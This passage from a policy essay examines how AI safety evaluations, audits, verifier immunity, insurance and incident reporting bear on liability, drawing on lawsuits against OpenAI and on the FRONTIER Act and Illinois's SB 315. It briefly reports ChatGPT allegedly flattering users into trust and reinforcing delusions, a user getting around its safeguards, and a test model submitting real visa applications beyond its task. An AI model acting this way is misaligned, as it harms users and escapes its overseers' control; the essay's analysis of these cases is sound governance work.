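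Their complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own test results. According to the complaint, GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested on single prompts, but scored only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges. If the complaint describes the tests correctly, the first one had the same gap as the warfarin developer's evaluation.

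On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal response that November, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jurors could take those messages as evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

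On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). Florida had sued in June.

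The states rely on consumer protection law. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks adequately. Evaluations play a different role in this kind of claim than in a negligence case, where a developer can present them as evidence of care. Here the states can compare what the company told the public with what its tests had shown, so a frank internal report could make a reassuring advertisement much harder to defend. A developer that had published the limits of its tests would be in a stronger position.

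OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards, in August. In this public defence, OpenAI described the current product and did not mention a passed evaluation. Features added after a harm may reduce future risk, but they are weak evidence that the earlier product was safe.

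The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua reports that some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. Developers would then need a safety evaluation to continue the work, whereas a liability shield would let them use one as a defence after someone was hurt.

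In an earlier case, a court allowed such claims to proceed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his death. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered how the company had tested the app.

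These lawsuits are poor evidence about ordinary claims. Attorneys general have their own lawyers and can afford a long case against a famous company, and the deaths of teenagers attract wide attention. A family with a less dramatic injury and no internal company documents may never find a lawyer, and a passed safety test may well make finding one harder.

### Could this discourage testing?

A developer might conclude from the Raines' complaint that publishing more test results would only help people sue it. Claimants can say that it rushed if its records show few tests, or that it knew of a fault if they show that staff found one and released the model anyway. According to Viscusi, jurors interviewed after a trial over a burning GM truck kept returning to the point that "they knew". OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4o flattery problem could help claimants in the same way, because the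 company admits there that some testers thought the model felt slightly off.

Viscusi argues that such verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing risks systematically. In 2014, GM recalled millions of cars, many because of faulty ignition switches that the company had linked to 13 deaths. GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and its 315-page internal report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. These facts fit Viscusi's argument, but poor management could also explain them.

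The figures from Viscusi's experiment show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose all ten families sue, each receives $800,000 in compensation, and 85% of them also receive the median punitive award. A carmaker that had done no analysis would pay about $16.5 million, less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. One that had used the regulators' method would pay about $93 million, so making the car safer would save it money. Jurors like these would push a company to remove a danger it had studied, but would also make it cheaper not to study the danger.

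AI developers probably have less incentive to avoid testing. Illinois now requires audits of large developers, and claimants can use a developer's failure to run an obvious test against it. Developers can often correct a fault before release by retraining the model or adding a check, and a record of finding and fixing it would help them in court. They have most reason to avoid tests that might reveal a fault that is expensive to fix, such as one that would delay a release by months.

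Viscusi proposes legal protection for risk analyses, so that a company does not face punitive damages merely because it examined a danger thoroughly. This would be much narrower than a shield for passing a test, since the company could still be liable for a bad decision. But judges and jurors would find the distinction hard to apply, because a memo showing that a company studied a danger also shows that the company knew about the danger.

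## Rules that keep responsibility with the developer

Legislators can require or reward safety evaluations without letting the result decide who pays when a product hurts someone. Several kinds of rules are meant to do this, and each addresses a different weakness of a passed evaluation.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Where it has been tried | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification does not remove liability | Companies use an audit as an excuse | EU supply-chain law, Illinois's SB 315 | Gives no reason to volunteer for an audit |
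| Protection only for tested hazards, lost if the maker hid evidence | A narrow test protects against every claim | Texas, Michigan | Disputes about what the test covered and what the maker knew |
| Certificates that lapse or can be withdrawn | The product or its dangers change | Payment-card security | Holders cannot rely on the certificate |
| Testing in use | Products behave differently under test | Vehicle emissions | Expense and, for AI, loss of privacy |
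| Executives who sign | Many people contribute and nobody answers | US company accounts, British banks | Defensive paperwork |
| Compulsory insurance | The maker cannot pay | Cars, nuclear power | Insured people may take less care |
| Immunity with a compensation fund | Lawsuits drive out a useful product | US vaccines | Less pressure to make the product safer |

### Clauses that preserve liability

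The simplest rule lets a company hire a verifier but keeps the company liable. The European Union included such a rule in its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. Courts may hold these companies liable even if they used independent verification. Under this rule, KiK could not have defeated a claim over the Karachi factory fire just by pointing to earlier audits.

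Amendments in February 2026 weakened the clause. The 2024 directive had also given victims a right to damages throughout the EU, but the amendments removed that right and left liability to each country's law. The clause now helps victims only if national law gives them a claim. The directive also now covers fewer companies, mainly those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and they have until July 2029 to comply.

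A clause like this gives companies no reason to volunteer for an audit, so it works best when the law makes audits compulsory. Illinois included both the clause and compulsory audits in SB 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings.

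Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer's new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Passing an audit therefore gives a developer no defence to an injury claim. The Act also gives victims no new claim, because only the attorney general can enforce it, as Wilson Sonsini points out. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue.

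The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. A developer could pass by following a weak framework, so it matters that the audit does not protect the developer in court.

### Protection limited to what the test covered

Legislators who want to reward developers for passing a test can limit the protection to the hazards the test covered. The Texas Supreme Court in effect applied this limit when it refused to protect Kia in the air bag case. In the worked example of a developer choosing how much to spend on safety, such a narrow shield added little incentive to take the test. It would also need a clear definition of each hazard. Without one, the warfarin developer would argue that its evaluation covered medical advice, and the family would argue that it covered only single medical questions. To avoid that dispute, a law could require the developer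 to state before release which uses, users and lengths of conversation its tests represent.

A developer should also lose its protection if it hid evidence of danger, but Michigan's experience shows that this exception can fail. A 1995 state law gave drug makers immunity unless they had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the Food and Drug Administration's decision. In 2001, the US Supreme Court held in a different case that people could not sue a company under state law for defrauding the agency, because punishing such fraud was the agency's job. A federal appeals court then ruled that injured people in Michigan could use the exception only if the agency itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four.

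A federal AI law could avoid this problem by stating that any court hearing an injury claim may decide whether the developer hid evidence. It could also make the developer prove that it disclosed what it knew, since the developer has the records.

### Certificates that lapse

Payment-card networks make protection depend on compliance at the time of the harm. Shops and processors that handle card numbers must follow a security standard written by the networks, and an approved assessor checks the largest ones every year. Under Visa's safe harbour, a bank escaped Visa's fines after a data breach only if investigators found that the shop or processor it worked with was fully compliant at the time.

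Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that thieves had broken into its network. They had stolen the details of about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March and restored it in May after a new assessment. Heartland agreed to pay Visa, Mastercard and American Express more than $100 million. The retailer Target also passed an assessment about two months before thieves began taking the details of 40 million cards from its systems in 2013.

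This arrangement gives companies a reason to stay secure between assessments, but it offers them little certainty. In 2009 a Visa executive said that investigators had never found a company compliant at the time of its breach. The standard may have worked, so that only careless companies suffered breaches. Investigators who know that thieves got in may also be able to find a lapse at almost any company, and developers fear that jurors will do the same.

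An AI safety certificate could lapse on events specified in advance, such as a fixed date, a major change to the model's instructions or tools, or a confirmed report of serious harm that the tests had missed. The developer could rely on the certificate until one of these events occurred, and would know when to test again.

### Testing products in use

Regulators can also keep testing products that people have bought. American car makers must test samples of customers' cars, and the Environmental Protection Agency can order a recall if a substantial number of properly maintained cars exceed the emissions limits. EU countries must check at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered.

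Retesting helps only if it resembles real use. Testers in the American programme missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating because they put customers' cars through the same laboratory test.

For chat models, the equivalent is to check a random sample of real conversations. To protect users' privacy, a regulator could ask the developer to run an agreed search on its own computers and report only the number of failures. An outsider would then have to check that the developer ran the search properly.

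### Executives who sign

When many people contribute to a release, a law can make one of them answer for it. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports. Those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they act wilfully. In Britain, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities since 2016, and regulators can fine managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own area.

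A British bank's reliance on a supplier's assurance closely resembles a developer's reliance on a passed evaluation. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble using their accounts. The sister company had said it was ready. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank had obtained enough assurance of the sister company's readiness. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, so both the company and the individual were penalised.

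Executives may respond by collecting signatures from their subordinates, which adds paperwork but not scrutiny. A company may also give the duty to a manager who has no power to delay a release, creating another moral crumple zone. The law should therefore assign the duty to someone who can stop the release, and require that person to state what the tests did not cover.

### Insurance and compensation funds

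Liability gives victims nothing if the developer cannot pay. When the implant maker PIP became insolvent, its victims could still pursue TÜV, which had to be insured. Legislators could similarly require developers to have liability insurance before releasing a model.

But people with insurance may take less care. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more, but that would be hard with AI because they have little data on past losses and a single failure could produce claims from many customers at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, so a compulsory scheme might need government support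 at first.

Insurance could also make evaluations valuable even if they gave no legal protection. An insurer that must pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to choose a strict evaluator, just as the companies that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety benefit from honest crash ratings. A developer with good results would pay a lower premium, but people harmed by its product would keep their claims.

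The American vaccine programme offers victims money in exchange for limits on their right to sue. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents pays for the fund. Claimants do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or its maker careless. If they suffer an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays up to $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and often pays the lawyers of claimants who lose. Claimants can reject the programme's decision and sue, but the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

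An AI fund would be hard to run the same way because doctors can list the known reactions to a vaccine, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose chat model might do. A fund could still cover harms that leave clear records, such as an overdose after a model gave the wrong dose in writing. But a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so the fund would need either a regulator as demanding as the FDA or fees that rise with each developer's record of harm.

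Victims also depend on how generous the fund is. A separate American fund covers emergency products such as Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers have even stronger immunity. By 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of about 14,000 claims over Covid-19 products.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American plan for continuing verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

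The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether it controls catastrophic risks adequately, including risks from models that only its own staff use. The process would work like this:

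1. The IVO reports to the government and the developer at least every six months, and lists any corrections the developer should make.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
3. If new information or a change to a model means that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
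4. If the IVO concludes that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This gives it a reason to document problems in writing. Government officials could also order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat. But the bill does not require such rechecks, and it lets developers choose their own IVO instead of assigning one at random.

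The bill neither gives developers immunity for a favourable assessment nor states that their liability is unaffected. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors had laws like Illinois's in mind. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability.

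A developer might still argue that the bill bars some injury claims. Its ban covers any "other requirement" in the three areas, and in *Riegel* the US Supreme Court treated negligence and strict liability duties as "requirements". A developer could therefore say that no jury may find it careless for failing to publish a test result or hire a second auditor. Victims would reply that negligence law is neither new nor aimed at developers. They have the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the sentence in the Illinois bill that preserves existing remedies.

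A favourable assessment could also influence jurors more than it should. Under the bill, a developer's controls are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $10 billion in benefits and carries $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model would meet the bill's test without the safeguard, even though leaving it out would probably be negligent. If jurors hear that a government-licensed body approved the developer's controls, a judge should explain that a developer can meet the bill's test and still be negligent.

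The assessments could help victims too. The developer and the IVO would have to keep each full report and its supporting material for at least five years, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. If the developer had refused to make a correction that an IVO recommended, victims would have strong evidence.

### Should verifiers be immune?

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs much stronger protection than it gives developers. Under section 5(q), nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which claimants would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property would have no claim, even if the IVO had committed wilful misconduct. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the government's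 rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency medical products. The defendant must have acted for a wrongful purpose, known that there was no justification and disregarded a very great risk, so recklessness is not enough. Unlike that law, the bill does not pair its immunity with a compensation fund.

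Supporters of immunity can argue that without it, few organisations could afford to verify AI developers. A non-profit with a few dozen staff cannot pay for a disaster that kills thousands, and insurers may refuse to cover it. Fear of lawsuits might also lead verifiers to fill their reports with disclaimers when officials need a clear judgment. Immunity could also help keep responsibility with the developer, which decides whether to release the model and could not recover its losses by suing the verifier.

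Critics can reply that careless verification has victims too. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, those victims would have nobody left to sue. Immunity would also make it harder to find out what went wrong, because the bill bars claimants from demanding an IVO's documents until a court has had the chance to dismiss the case. Claimants would have to allege wilful misconduct before seeing the evidence for it, though they might get some of the same documents by suing the developer.

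How much immunity weakens an IVO's incentives depends on what else it could lose. Suppose an IVO expects $5 million in future fees from a developer that should fail its assessment. If it approves the developer, there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe follows and victims win their case. The IVO has $50 million in assets, so without immunity it expects to lose $0.5 million to lawsuits. If nobody rechecks its work, that is too little to deter it. But if government rechecks have a 10% chance of exposing the bad approval, and the IVO would then lose a licence worth $60 million, its expected loss from rechecks is $6 million, which is enough to deter it even with immunity.

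On these figures, immunity does little harm if rechecks are frequent, so Congress should require frequent rechecks. The bill also sets fines for developers that break its verification rules but none for IVOs. An IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, though it could also be prosecuted under general criminal law if it lied to the government.

A liability cap is one compromise between full liability and near-total immunity. German law caps what a careless auditor of a listed company owes that company at €16 million, and removes the cap if the auditor acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Congress could set a similar cap, require IVOs to carry insurance up to that amount, and leave them fully liable for recklessness. Some American states let a defendant reduce its share of the damages by blaming someone who is not in the case. Congress should stop developers from using this rule to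 blame an immune IVO, because victims could not recover the IVO's share from anyone.

### Auditors without agreed standards

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord in which they promised to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

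The accord contained no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have since agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when a committee of independent board members should also aim to meet to review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

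The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and each company will apply its own standards. The accord is voluntary, so hiring an auditor gives a company no legal protection. But regulators might sue a company for misleading consumers if it advertised an audit it had not had.

The new laws rely on auditing standards that barely exist for AI. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. The closest equivalents for AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a standard in 2023 for how organisations manage AI and another in 2025 for the bodies that certify those organisations. Both concern management systems, as TÜV's audit of PIP's quality system did, and do not establish whether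 a particular model is safe.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest involves a time-limited review, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. These labels would help a court distinguish a brief review from a thorough one. They would still need to list the hazards the auditor examined, because even a rigorous audit of biological weapons risk does not assess risks involving warfarin.

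Congress could write technical standards into law, but they might soon be out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license verifiers instead. Each verifier would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them current. This is more flexible, but developers could look for the verifier with the easiest tests. Much would depend on the minimum requirements for assessments, which the government would have to set within 180 days.

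### Relief for companies that report incidents

The Trump administration has also considered reducing companies' liability for reporting their failures. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reported in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the administration's AI task force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way to report them.

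In November the task force changed its approach. At a meeting, it told federal agencies that their old standards for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be discouraging companies from sharing important information, according to an unnamed official quoted in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. It recommended that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) dates the meeting to 12 November. Companies cannot rely on this private recommendation until an agency adopts it. As reported, it concerns penalties from regulators and would not stop injured people from suing.

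One advantage of giving developers legal relief for reporting failures, rather than for passing safety evaluations, is that they must disclose a failure to get it. American aviation has used a similar system since the 1970s. Pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

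The task force's proposal needs similar limits. If agencies forgave whatever a company reported, a developer could take a foolish risk and escape the penalty by confessing. Agencies could instead reduce penalties only for accidental failures that the developer reported promptly and fixed. A 2015 law takes a different approach. It protects companies from claims over how they share information about cyberattacks, but it does not excuse weak security. The law was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

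Injured people also need access to what companies report. Under the engrossed version of SB 315, developers must report critical incidents to Illinois within 72 hours, but the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. The state will publish only combined, anonymous information. That protects companies' secrets, but it could leave victims unaware that others had suffered the same harm.

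### The warfarin case under these rules

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act would have helped the man who took too much warfarin much. Both concern catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so no auditor working under them would have had to look at medication. The FRONTIER Act would not have made the developer's auditor immune in his case, because its immunity covers only catastrophic risks. His family would still struggle to win against that auditor, who had promised only to check the results against the developer's criteria.

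Testing in use would have had the best chance of saving him of all these rules. Suppose 20,000 people a month each have a conversation with the model to track their tablets, and it keeps a wrong number in 20 of those conversations. If the developer checked a random 1,000 of the 20,000 each month, it would have about a 64% chance of including at least one bad one. Even if reviewers noticed the mistake only half the time, they would have about a 92% chance of finding the fault within five months, before the man began his conversation, though the developer would still have had to act on it.

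Requiring an executive to sign for the release might also have helped, because the executive would have had to state that nobody had tested the model in long conversations. The executive could then have ordered those tests or stopped the model from tracking doses. A certificate that lapsed when the model changed would have helped only if the developer had changed the model in those five months and a new test had covered long conversations.

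Under a clause preserving liability, the developer could not use the auditor's certificate to end the case over the death, but the family would still have to prove negligence or a defect. A rule that shields developers only from claims over tested hazards should give the family the same chance, as long as the court defined the hazard as narrowly as the test did. Compulsory insurance would matter mainly if the developer was too small to pay damages.

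A fund like the one for vaccines could pay the family up to $250,000 for the death without proof of a defect. If they had to give up their lawsuit in return, they might never learn whether a manager had dropped the long test conversations. Giving the developer relief for reporting would not affect the family's claim, and it might encourage the developer to tell regulators quickly that other patients could be taking double doses.
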